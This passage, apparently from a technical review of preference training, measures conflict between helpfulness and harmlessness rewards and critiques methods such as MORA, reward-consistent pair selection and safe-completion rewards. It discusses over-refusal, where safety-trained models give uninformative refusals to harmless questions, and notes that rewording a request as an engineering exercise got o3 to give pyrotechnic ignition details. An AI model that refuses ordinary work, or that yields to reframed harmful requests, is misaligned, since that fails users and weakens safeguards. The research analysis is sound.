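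In small groups, a response's label often depends on which other responses were sampled. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, took four responses to each of 128 prompts and enlarged each group to 64 by adding new responses. This changed 16% of the original responses' labels with two rewards and 27% with three. Even in groups of 64, replacing the other 63 responses changed 5% to 6% of the labels. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem, because whether one response dominates another depends only on those two. In training runs with groups of four, 88% of responses labelled as conflicted under two rewards dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in their group.

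The "conflicted" label can also be misleading about quality. Xu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for longer reasoning. Of the conflicted responses, 23% made exactly the right calls. These responses had the highest possible score for correctness, so they could only count as conflicted if their reasoning was shorter than the group's average.

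The share of conflicted rollouts also rises with the number of dimensions. If scores are unrelated and fall evenly on either side of the average, half of all rollouts are conflicted when there are two dimensions, and three quarters when there are three. Liu and colleagues found more conflict early in training with three rewards than with two, but unrelated rewards would have produced that pattern too.

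### How many rollouts to sample

If each rollout passes on all dimensions with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent rollouts does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table gives this chance for $p=2\%$. The last column gives an upper bound on $p$ when none of the $N$ rollouts passes. The bound is the value of $p$ at which $N$ failures would happen only 5% of the time.

| Rollouts | Chance of at least one joint success if $p=2\%$ | Upper limit on $p$ after no success |
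|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 17.1% |
| 32 | 48% | 8.9% |
| 64 | 73% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 1.2% |

A developer who samples only 16 rollouts will usually miss a kind of response that the policy writes one time in fifty. Even 64 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of up to about 4.6%. To conclude that the pass rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 failures in a row.

The expected share of rollouts at each score doesn't change with $N$, the number sampled per prompt. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses to some prompt deserve full marks for helpfulness. On average, 10% of the sample will get full marks whether it contains 16 rollouts or 64, but the chance of finding at least one such rollout rises from 81% to 99.9%. Huang and colleagues sampled 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt and took flat score shares as a sign of a ceiling, but the shares would be flat whether or not there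 was one. To look for a ceiling, a developer has to track the best rollout, meaning a single response that does well on every preference, because the most helpful of 64 rollouts is often not the safest.

Averaging $p$ over prompts can hide prompts on which the policy almost never succeeds. Suppose $p$ is 4% on half the prompts and zero on the rest, so the average is 2%. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the policy succeeds at least once on 46% of prompts, compared with 73% if $p$ were 2% everywhere. With 256 rollouts, the figures are 50% and 99.4%. If the success rate levels off below 100% as rollouts increase, this suggests that some prompts have a pass rate near zero, and the developer can read the responses to those prompts.

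A developer needs fewer rollouts per prompt to estimate a correlation if there are many prompts. For a single prompt with 16 rollouts, unrelated scores will give a correlation between about −0.5 and +0.5 in 95% of samples. With 64 rollouts, the range shrinks to about ±0.25. But with 200 prompts and 16 rollouts each, the developer can estimate the overall within-prompt correlation to within about ±0.04. This overall figure can hide differences between prompts, since correlations of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half can cancel out. The developer should therefore also check how the correlations vary between kinds of prompt.

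### When different prompts are mixed

Suppose one prompt gives three rollouts that score (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another gives (7, 1), (8, 2) and (9, 3). Within each prompt, the more helpful rollout is always the safer one, and the correlation is +1. If the developer pools all six rollouts, the correlation drops to −0.86 and pairwise agreement falls from 100% to 40%. This happens because every response to the first prompt is safer and less helpful than every response to the second, so all nine pairs that cross between the prompts disagree.

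Mixing responses from different prompts can also hide a conflict. If the responses to one prompt score (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and the responses to another score (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7), the correlation is −1 within each prompt but +0.86 in the combined list. This can happen when an easy prompt gets high scores on everything and a hard one gets low scores. The formula for $r_{\text{within}}$ avoids both errors by subtracting each prompt's average first.

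In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) report the clearest published figures on rank agreement. They scored responses from a fine-tuned model that had not yet been trained on the objectives. They counted how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, which would be 50% by chance, and also computed Spearman's rank correlation.

| Task | Objectives | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
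|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant data | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Anthropic's assistant data | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, with a different quality scorer | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

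Lee and colleagues conclude that the dialogue objectives systematically conflict, while the summary objectives are close to independent. However, they computed the figures over the test set without restricting pairs to the same prompt, and they don't mention repeated sampling. Most of the pairs therefore probably compare answers to different prompts.

Such comparisons are risky for two reasons. First, scores from a reward model trained on pairs of responses aren't comparable between prompts. Second, each of these two reward models is extrapolating when it scores the other's kind of prompt. One learned from only the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's data and the other from only the harmlessness comparisons, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the type of prompt and the labeller's objective are perfectly correlated in that data.

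The mixture of ordinary and dangerous prompts probably does not fully explain the low agreement, because agreement was just as low on BeaverTails, where Lee and colleagues describe the prompts as genuinely harmful. But harmful prompts also differ from one another, and the harmlessness model favors refusals, so the true within-prompt agreement could be higher or lower than 26%. Sampling 16 rollouts per prompt and comparing them only with one another would measure it directly.

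The conflict between humour and helpfulness may be largely about length. The humour scorer gives higher scores to short, casual replies, while the helpfulness scorer gives higher scores to thorough ones. The policies could write no more than 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for both a full answer and a joke.

Even so, the figures for summaries fit what happened after training. When Lee and colleagues trained one policy to follow any weighting of the second summary scorer and faithfulness, it gave nearly identical summaries whatever the weights. Separate policies for each weighting differed only slightly. The scores conflicted so little that changing the weights had hardly any trade-off to control.

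### A comparison of two measures

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared helpfulness with a second objective by measuring their conflict rate and their correlation. The *conflict rate* is the share of labelled pairs of answers to the same prompt in which the two objectives favour different answers. The correlation was computed across 400 prompts, using ArmoRM's scores on both objectives for one new answer to each prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez then trained policies with several weightings of the two objectives and recorded when both scores improved.

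| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate, same prompt | Correlation, across prompts | Weightings that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.981 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.911 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.095 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: verbosity | 22.6% | −0.162 | Only with 90% on helpfulness |
| HelpSteer: concision | 77.4% | 0.162 | None |
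| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.854 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.879 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.810 | None |

The two measures give opposite results for helpfulness and concision (verbosity with the sign reversed). Across prompts, concise answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Between two answers to the same prompt, people rated the more verbose one as more helpful 77% of the time, excluding ties. Pooling answers from different prompts could cause this reversal, for example if the model is most verbose on questions it answers badly. But the measures also used different answers and raters, so pooling may not be the only cause. The conflict rate was the better predictor, since no weighting improved both helpfulness and concision.

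Neither measure predicted the results for UltraFeedback, where correlations were high and conflict rates moderate but no policy improved both scores. Part of the reason seems to be that some of the trained policies wrote long, repetitive answers. These averaged about 970 words, and over 95% of them repeated at least one four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers from the same policies with a repetition penalty, the answers were 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which was much closer to what the correlations had suggested. The generation settings had therefore caused at least part of the apparent trade-off. ArmoRM scored both sets of answers and may score repetition lower than people would, so a second scorer would be needed to measure how much of the trade-off the settings caused.

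### Selection and noise

Leaving out some of the rollouts can make two preferences appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose each rollout has an even chance of passing a helpfulness test and an independent even chance of passing a harmlessness test. The four combinations of results are equally likely, and the correlation between the tests is zero. A developer then deletes the rollouts that fail both tests, because they seem useless. Among the remaining three quarters, every rollout that fails one test passes the other, and the correlation is −0.5.

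Other filters hide conflicts. The method by Liu and colleagues removes conflicted rollouts before updating the policy. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation among the rollouts that survive this filter in a large group is $2/\pi$, or +0.64. The method by Liao and colleagues trains the policy only on the largest set of rollouts whose order on one chosen dimension matches their order on the weighted total. A developer who wants to measure conflict therefore has to save the scores before applying either filter.

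Random scoring errors shrink correlations towards zero. If the true correlation is $r$ and the two scores have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the expected correlation between the scores is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

With a true correlation of −0.60 and a reliability of 0.67 for both scores, the developer will observe a correlation of about −0.40. Averaging four scorings of each response raises the reliability to 0.89 and the observed correlation to −0.53. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, corrects for this attenuation as long as the reliabilities come from rollouts of the same prompt and the errors on the two dimensions are independent, which they are not when there is a halo effect.

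Errors have the opposite effect on a search for joint successes. Suppose no rollout truly passes on both dimensions, but the judge wrongly passes 1% of them. The chance of at least one false success is 15% with 16 rollouts and 47% with 64. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that the top-scoring one was scored wrongly, as with the terrible UltraFeedback answers that got a 10. A person should read the apparent successes, or at least score them again with a different judge.

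### A measure for whole datasets

Researchers can also look for conflict in preference data without sampling from a policy. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, train a single-score reward model on all of a dataset's dimensions and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each dimension $s$. They then make a copy for each dimension $i$, train that copy further on dimension $i$ alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on every other dimension. Their measure, alignment dimension conflict, averages the squares of the losses and counts any gain as zero:

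$$\text{ADC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min(\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0)\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, suppose further training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8 points. The result is $(100+64)/2=82$.

Wu and colleagues report 85.04 for Anthropic's data and 67.23 for UltraFeedback. Their own dataset, Hummer, gets 14.35, or 11.04 when the initial training draws more examples from whichever dimensions the model is worst at. Because the measure squares lost accuracy, it exaggerates these differences. If accuracy is in percentage points, the square roots give typical losses of 9.2 points for Anthropic's data, 8.2 for UltraFeedback and 3.3 for the better Hummer result. The loss for Anthropic's data is therefore less than three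 times Hummer's, although its score on the measure is more than seven times as high.

Hummer's low figure comes largely from how the dataset was built. GPT-4 proposed 37 dimensions from 400 UltraFeedback pairs, then reduced them to six meant to conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Harmlessness is not included. Each pair was then assigned only to the dimension on which its two answers differed most. If one answer has much more depth and the other is slightly more concise, the pair appears only under depth, and the dataset doesn't record which answer was more concise. This may make the data easier to train on, but a user who wants both depth and conciseness still faces a trade-off between them.

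The measure also depends on the reward model. Changing how examples were sampled during training lowered it from 14.35 to 11.04 on the same data, and Anthropic's early experiments suggest that a larger reward model might lower it further. Chance also raises the measure, because the formula counts losses and ignores gains. If accuracies merely fluctuate with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected result is 4.5. The measure is best suited to estimating how much a particular reward model will forget if a developer trains it further on one dimension.

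### One response, one policy and all possible responses

Researchers use "conflict" for three different things. One is a single response that is good on one dimension and bad on another, like the wasp-nest answer that gave detailed instructions but no precautions. This doesn't mean that the helpfulness caused the danger, because the writer could have added a sentence about protective clothing without making the answer less helpful.

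Correlations and pass rates measure whether a policy tends to gain on one dimension when it loses on another. This tendency can change during training even when the objectives stay the same. Liu and colleagues tracked the share of conflicted rollouts in several models learning to call tools. In some models the share started high and soon fell, while in others the conflict lasted longer or peaked later. When the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflict persisted throughout training. If conflict fades as the policy improves, it came at least partly from the policy's limited skill. Conflict that persists could come from the objectives, the prompts or the scorers, none of which changed.

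The strongest claim is that no possible response does well on both dimensions. No number of failed samples can prove this for a prompt, though a single real success would disprove it. If the policy writes a good response one time in a million, the chance of seeing one in 64 rollouts is about 0.006%. Sampling at a higher temperature may not help much. Liao and colleagues found that it added little variety in their fine-tuned model, so they mixed in responses from a stronger model. For measurement, a response from a stronger model or a person can likewise show that joint success is possible, but it must not count towards the policy's own pass rate.

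A developer can sometimes tell from the definitions that two preferences conflict, without sampling any responses. If a helpful answer to a question about making a bomb must contain working instructions and a harmless one must not, no response can pass on both. If helpfulness is instead defined to give credit for a good refusal, the developer has to sample responses to find out how often the policy writes one.

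## Safety and helpfulness: does the prompt set the limit?

If a policy never writes an answer that is both safe and helpful, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may not allow such an answer. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues argued that the prompt is the cause. They claimed that a prompt with a single purpose, such as a plainly harmful request, limits the rewards any answer can earn, and that neither more sampling nor a better training algorithm can overcome this limit. They therefore proposed rewriting the prompts. The models they trained this way score well on both safety and helpfulness, but the experiments provide little evidence for their explanation.

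### The rollout study

Huang and colleagues took harmful prompts from SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from HelpSteer2, and sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each from a fine-tuned model that had not yet had preference training. A language model rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled it safe or unsafe. On the ordinary prompts, the share of responses scoring 4 or 5 for helpfulness changed by less than 2% between the smallest and largest samples. On the harmful prompts, over 30% of responses scored 1, and larger samples did not reduce that share.

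The researchers took these flat shares as a sign of a ceiling, but independent sampling would keep them flat with or without one. Their chart is easy to misread because it is labeled Pass@N, which usually means the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, while the bars show the share of all responses at each score. The chart also shows helpfulness scores and safety rates separately, so a reader can't tell whether the helpful responses to harmful prompts were the unsafe ones.

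The researchers also trained models on the rollouts. For each prompt, they took the safe response with the highest reward-model score as the preferred one and the unsafe response with the lowest score as the rejected one. If every response was safe, they rejected the lowest-scoring one. They ran DPO on the safety and helpfulness data, either in sequence or together. In the table, the harmless rate is the share of answers to AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, that Llama Guard labelled safe. The win rate is how often a judge found the model's answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, more helpful than the starting model's.

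| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Original safety pairs only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Original helpfulness pairs only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| In sequence, 16 rollouts | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| In sequence, 32 rollouts | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| In sequence, 64 rollouts | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Together, 16 rollouts | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Together, 32 rollouts | 99.6% | 53.0% |
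| Together, 64 rollouts | 99.4% | 54.3% |

More rollouts didn't help when the model trained on both sets together. But if the prompts set a limit on helpfulness, that limit should be the same whether the model trains on the two sets together or in sequence. With the same prompt sources and number of rollouts, training on both together raised the win rate by 8 to 19 points over training in sequence. Training on HelpSteer2's original pairs gave a win rate of 68.3%, so a win rate above 54% is possible with its prompts, although that model was safe on only 30% of harmful requests.

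Going from 16 rollouts to 64 is also a small change for DPO, which trains on only two responses selected from each group. If reward scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above it. Sampling four times as many responses therefore raises the best score by half a standard deviation, and some of that increase is error in the reward model.

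AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so a low win rate there means the model has become less helpful with harmless questions. It doesn't show whether a harmful question can have a safe and helpful answer.

### A judge that ignores harm

The judge's instructions explain the low scores on harmful prompts more simply. The judge is told not to mark an answer down for being illegal, unethical, toxic or dangerous. An answer with no useful information gets a 1, and one that does everything the user asked, in detail, gets a 5. When a user wants help planning a burglary, a plain refusal therefore gets a 1, and only an unsafe answer can get a 5.

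As Guo, Cui and colleagues wrote in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), which Huang and colleagues cite for their helpfulness scale, a highly helpful assistant would answer every question, even a dangerous one. By that definition, helpfulness necessarily conflicts with safety when a question is dangerous.

Their results also contain a conflict that the definition can't explain. They trained a model to accept a target for each goal in its prompt. The model averaged 7.11 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, with the helpfulness target at its maximum, but 4.09 with the harmlessness target at its maximum. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 3.37 to 7.30. Ordinary questions have answers that are both safe and helpful, so the drop on MT-Bench must come from the model and its training. The method's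 headline result, 7.11 for helpfulness and 7.30 for harmlessness, combines the best scores from different settings, and no single setting achieved both.

OpenAI has tried a more generous definition without rewriting the prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. On safety-related prompts, the reward for a response is

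$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

In the wasp-nest example, with the scores divided by 10, the detailed answer without precautions would get $0.9\times0.4=0.36$ and the shorter one with precautions would get $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. The answer that recommends pest control would get $0.3\times1=0.30$ if safe alternatives don't count as helpful. If they do, and its helpfulness rises to 0.7, it would get $0.7\times1=0.70$, the highest of the three.

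Yuan and colleagues used a separate 1-to-4 scale for testing, which the table compares with the scale in the rollout study. The entries marked "probably" are an interpretation, because the instructions don't cover refusals that offer alternatives.

| Answer to a harmful request | Huang and colleagues, 1 to 5 | Yuan and colleagues, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal with safety information | Probably 1 or 2 | 2 |
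| Refusal with concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal | Probably 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Full working instructions | 5 | No score, because the answer is unsafe |

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned from the new reward. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt. On malicious prompts, the two models gave about the same share of safe responses, but the safe responses from the model trained with the new reward scored more than one point higher on helpfulness, on average. Both models answered the same prompts, so the prompts did not limit safe responses to the refusal-trained model's level of helpfulness.

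Some of that gain follows from the definition, because the training reward and the test both gave credit for alternatives. A model that learns to add them will move from 1 to 2 or 3 without telling a malicious user anything more about the original request. The human evaluation is therefore useful, because the reviewers used their own judgment without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30%, with similar safety ratings (0.90 and 0.87). These figures mix harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts, so they don't show how much people value alternatives when the request is plainly malicious.

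The wording of a prompt affects what a policy writes. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Both versions asked for the same information, so the same answers were possible each time, and the wording changed only which of them o3 was likely to write.

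Ordinary users also value partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a harmless or malicious motive to imagine, then had each person rate eight responses to ambiguous requests. Responses that gave general information but nothing a user could act on drew less than half the negative reactions of flat refusals. However, the six reward models in the study undervalued such responses, so a developer who lets a reward model choose the preferred response may pass over a good partial answer even when the policy has written one.

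User ratings would not remove the conflict, though, because participants liked full compliance best even when they imagined a malicious motive. An honesty scorer might also mark down partial answers, which Zheng and colleagues define as deliberately vague responses that seem cooperative and don't indicate that anything is missing.

### Two requests in one prompt

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, called MORA, combines a harmful request with a harmless one. It works as follows:

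1. Sample responses to harmful prompts, and keep the prompts on which average helpfulness is below 3.5.
2. Give each of these prompts and a random ordinary request to a language model, which writes four versions of a message containing both. One version might add the second request as a casual aside, and another might bury it in an angry rant.
3. Sample eight responses to each version. Llama Guard labels them safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores them.
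4. Discard any version whose eight responses are all safe or all unsafe.
5. For each remaining version $v$, compute the margin

$$M(v)=\max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y)-\min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)$$

6. Keep the version with the largest margin, and use its best safe response and worst unsafe response as a pair for DPO.

Suppose the safe responses to one version score 6 and 2 and the unsafe ones 3 and 1. The margin is $6-1=5$. If another version has a safe response at 5 and an unsafe one at −4, its margin is 9, so the method keeps that version. The resulting training pairs differ obviously in quality. But searching 32 responses for the widest gap also favours responses the reward model has scored wrongly, as happened with the mistaken 10s in UltraFeedback.

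One published example fuses two requests into one message. The user complains about the parking and asks how to get somebody's legally parked car towed, wanting to take the space, then writes "Anyway" and asks which distortions a therapist covers in cognitive behavioural therapy. A good response explains the distortions and declines to help with the towing.

Huang and colleagues made 5,856 of these examples and used them in place of the ordinary safety data. When they trained on safety and helpfulness together, using UltraFeedback for helpfulness, the model responded safely to 96.5% of AdvBench requests and had a win rate of 79.1% on AlpacaEval. MO-ODPO, a method that trains one policy to follow whatever weights appear in its prompt, got 95.0% and 69.1%. The safety difference is eight requests out of 520, which could be chance. The helpfulness difference is about 80 requests out of 805, which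 is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67, but MORA's scores in the two columns average 87.84. Its lead over the best competing method is therefore 5.8 points, not the reported 4.6. The error understates MORA's lead, so it doesn't weaken the result.

### What the fused prompts teach

Adding a harmless request gives the policy something it can safely help with, but it doesn't make the harmful request easier to answer. Suppose the judge scored helpfulness separately for the two halves of the towing message. A response that explains the therapy and refuses the towing would get a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. The highest average a safe response can get has risen from 1 to 3, but the towing request still gets a 1. A developer who saw only the average would think the conflict between safety and helpfulness had eased.

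The instructions for writing the fused prompts accurately describe their purpose as "Partial Refusal" training. This skill is useful because real users mix requests, and a model shouldn't ignore a chemistry question because the next sentence asks for something dangerous. In another published example, a user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and then how to make a bomb. The original model starts to answer both, while the MORA model declines to explain the bomb and works through the equation. When the user asks only about the bomb, the MORA model refuses and offers to help with safe chemistry experiments. The judge from the rollout study would probably give that refusal a 1 or a 2, much as before.

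The test results need a different explanation from the one Huang and colleagues give. AdvBench and AlpacaEval contain no fused prompts. Each request has one purpose, so no answer has to balance safety against helpfulness, and a policy could score perfectly by refusing everything in AdvBench and answering everything in AlpacaEval. MORA did better on these unchanged prompts than models trained on ordinary data, so the test prompts can't have been what held the other models back.

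The evidence better supports the narrower claim that training only on harmful prompts teaches a policy to give short refusals, which it then also gives to harmless questions. Huang and colleagues also make this point when they describe models that fall back on uninformative refusal templates. Anthropic's early assistant had a similar problem, which a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed.

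In one test, Huang and colleagues took a model already trained for helpfulness and trained it on 10,000 ordinary safety pairs plus up to 5,000 fused ones. As they added fused examples, the win rate rose to 73%, while the harmless rate stayed above 97%. But each fused example also contains a harmless request and a good answer to it, so they were adding helpfulness training to a stage that otherwise had none. The earlier fix suggests a control missing from this test, which is to put the same harmful and harmless requests in separate prompts. That might have worked just as well.

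The order of training still matters with fused prompts.

| Data | Order | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | Safety first | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary pairs | Helpfulness first | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| MORA | Safety first | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| MORA | Helpfulness first | 99.8% | 64.4% |

Doing the safety training last lowers helpfulness by 9.9 points with ordinary pairs and by 8.8 with MORA. Fused prompts therefore fix most of the damage helpfulness training does to safety, but hardly any of the damage safety training does to helpfulness. Huang and colleagues describe the method as robust to the order of training, but this is true only for safety.

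### Better pairs from the same prompts

An earlier method leaves the prompts alone and changes which responses go into each pair. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent when the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective:

$$r_j(x,y_w)>r_j(x,y_l)\quad\text{for every objective } j$$

A DPO update serves both safety and helpfulness when they favour the same response in a pair, but it has to go against one of them when they favour different responses. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for two training methods in which the second objective changes the size of each update but not its direction. The proof covers one pair at a time, so learning from a pair on which the two objectives agree could still make answers to other prompts less safe.

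HelpSteer2 found that the preferred response failed to beat the other on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. Two unrelated scores would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the conflict is less serious than the 40% figure suggests.

To see whether consistency matters, the researchers took a model trained for harmlessness and trained it further on helpfulness data.

| Further training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
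|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

The consistent pairs protected safety but gave only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps partly because there were fewer of them. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled eight new responses to each prompt and added the two original ones. From the reward-consistent pairs among these ten responses, they chose the one with the largest difference in helpfulness.

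With eight new responses, every prompt had at least one consistent pair. This is weak evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and all 45 can be inconsistent only if the harmlessness ranking exactly reverses the helpfulness ranking. For two unrelated scores without ties, the chance of that is one in 3.6 million. Even strongly conflicting objectives will nearly always rank at least one pair the same way.

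A consistent pair also needn't contain a good response. The four wasp-nest answers have no consistent pair for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the policy writes a fifth, useless answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, the other four all beat it on both. The detailed answer with no precautions, which scores 9 and 4, beats it by the most on helpfulness, so the method would train the policy to prefer that dangerous answer. MORA avoids this because it requires the preferred response to be safe in absolute terms.

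The method of Xu and colleagues still did well in their tests. After harmlessness training, a model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs had a harmless rate of 56.5% and a win rate, which measured helpfulness, of 72.3%. Training on the new pairs instead, drawn from the same prompts, gave a much higher harmless rate of 84.4% and a slightly lower win rate of 71.1%. However, the researchers used one-fifth of the learning rate for the new pairs, which would also have helped the model keep its earlier safety training.

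Their ablation on HelpSteer2 is more informative because it compares different ways of choosing pairs from sampled responses.

| How the pair was chosen | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in helpfulness, consistent or not | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Largest difference in helpfulness among consistent pairs | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| Random consistent pair | 86.7% | 55.0% |

Requiring consistency raised safety by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. That is a net gain if the two percentages matter equally, but it is still a trade-off. A similar trade-off appeared with three objectives. When Xu and colleagues trained for truthfulness and stopped requiring pairs to be consistent on helpfulness, the harmless rate rose from 62.1% to 72.3% and the win rate fell from 76.1% to 72.9%. In both experiments the prompts stayed the same, and the choice of responses alone changed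 the balance between safety and helpfulness.

Xu et al. and Huang et al. each trained a Llama 3 model in sequence on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. They used the same source datasets and three benchmarks, so their results are the closest available comparison between choosing better pairs and rewriting prompts.

| Helpfulness and truthfulness data | Method | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Truthfulness |
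|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Reward consistency | 86.3% | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| UltraFeedback | MORA | 99.7% | 76.6% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Reward consistency | 85.6% | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | MORA | 99.9% | 72.5% | 71.0% |

MORA is ahead by 13 to 14 points on safety and about 5 on truthfulness, while helpfulness is nearly the same. If single-purpose prompts had been holding helpfulness down, rewriting them should have raised it. The safety lead may be partly specific to the scorer, because Llama Guard helped select MORA's training pairs and then graded its AdvBench answers. Xu and colleagues selected pairs with their own reward models and used Llama Guard only for the test.

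Huang and colleagues' three-objective table does not include this comparison, although it reuses other figures from *Reward Consistency*. One Llama 3 row is labeled MODPO, a training method, but its numbers match those Xu and colleagues reported for two other ways of preparing the data. The reused figures come from separate experiments, so small differences could come from changes in the judge or the training settings.

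As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of MORA or a reply to it. The most useful replication would train one model on fused prompts and another on the same requests as separate prompts, with the same number of rollouts and rule for choosing pairs. It would then score both models' answers to purely harmful prompts under two definitions of helpfulness, one that gives credit for a good refusal and one that doesn't.

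## Combining the scores, for one trade-off or many

Even with better pairs and better prompts, a developer who trains on several scores has to decide how much harmlessness to give up for a gain in helpfulness. The developer needs a rule for which responses to make more probable, and the usual one is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that add up to one.

### Putting the scores on one scale

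A score's influence on the weighted total depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 10, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated and follow normal distributions. With equal weights, helpfulness accounts for 99% of the variance in the total. The total ranks two responses in the same order as helpfulness 97% of the time, and in the same order as harmlessness 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If a developer puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness, the total still depends mostly on helpfulness, because $0.2\times10$ is more than $0.8\times1$.

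Developers therefore rescale the scores before adding them. The table shows what four methods do to the scores of four responses on one dimension.

| Original score | Min-max | Rank | Soft rank | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −1.70 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.54 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.001 |

*Min-max rescaling* subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. It keeps the gaps between scores in proportion, but the extreme scores set the scale, so a single 10 puts the other three responses in the bottom quarter of the range. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) scales its rewards linearly to roughly 0 to 1 this way, which requires knowing each reward's range in advance.

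*Rank rescaling* replaces each score with the share of the other responses that it beats. Outliers no longer matter, but neither does the size of any gap, so an answer that could kill somebody may rank only one place below a slightly careless one. The best response in a bad batch also gets full marks. Lee and colleagues use a softer version,

$$\tilde r_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_j-r_{j'})\big)$$

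where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch. A large $\tau$ gives ordinary ranks, and a smaller one keeps some information about the gaps. The table uses their setting, $\tau=1$.

*Log-sigmoid rescaling* replaces a score $r$ with $\log\sigma(r-m)$, where $m$ is the score of a reference response (2.5 in the table). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the log of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. It keeps the differences between poor responses and flattens those between good ones, so a policy gains little by raising a score that is already high. Adding up the rescaled scores therefore favours balanced responses. For example, a response that scores 10 and 1 on two dimensions has a higher plain sum than one that scores 3 and 3 (11 against 6), but a lower log-sigmoid sum (−1.70 against −0.95). Because Bradley-Terry scores can shift by a constant from one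 prompt to the next, the developer has to choose $m$ separately for each prompt.

### What weighted sums miss

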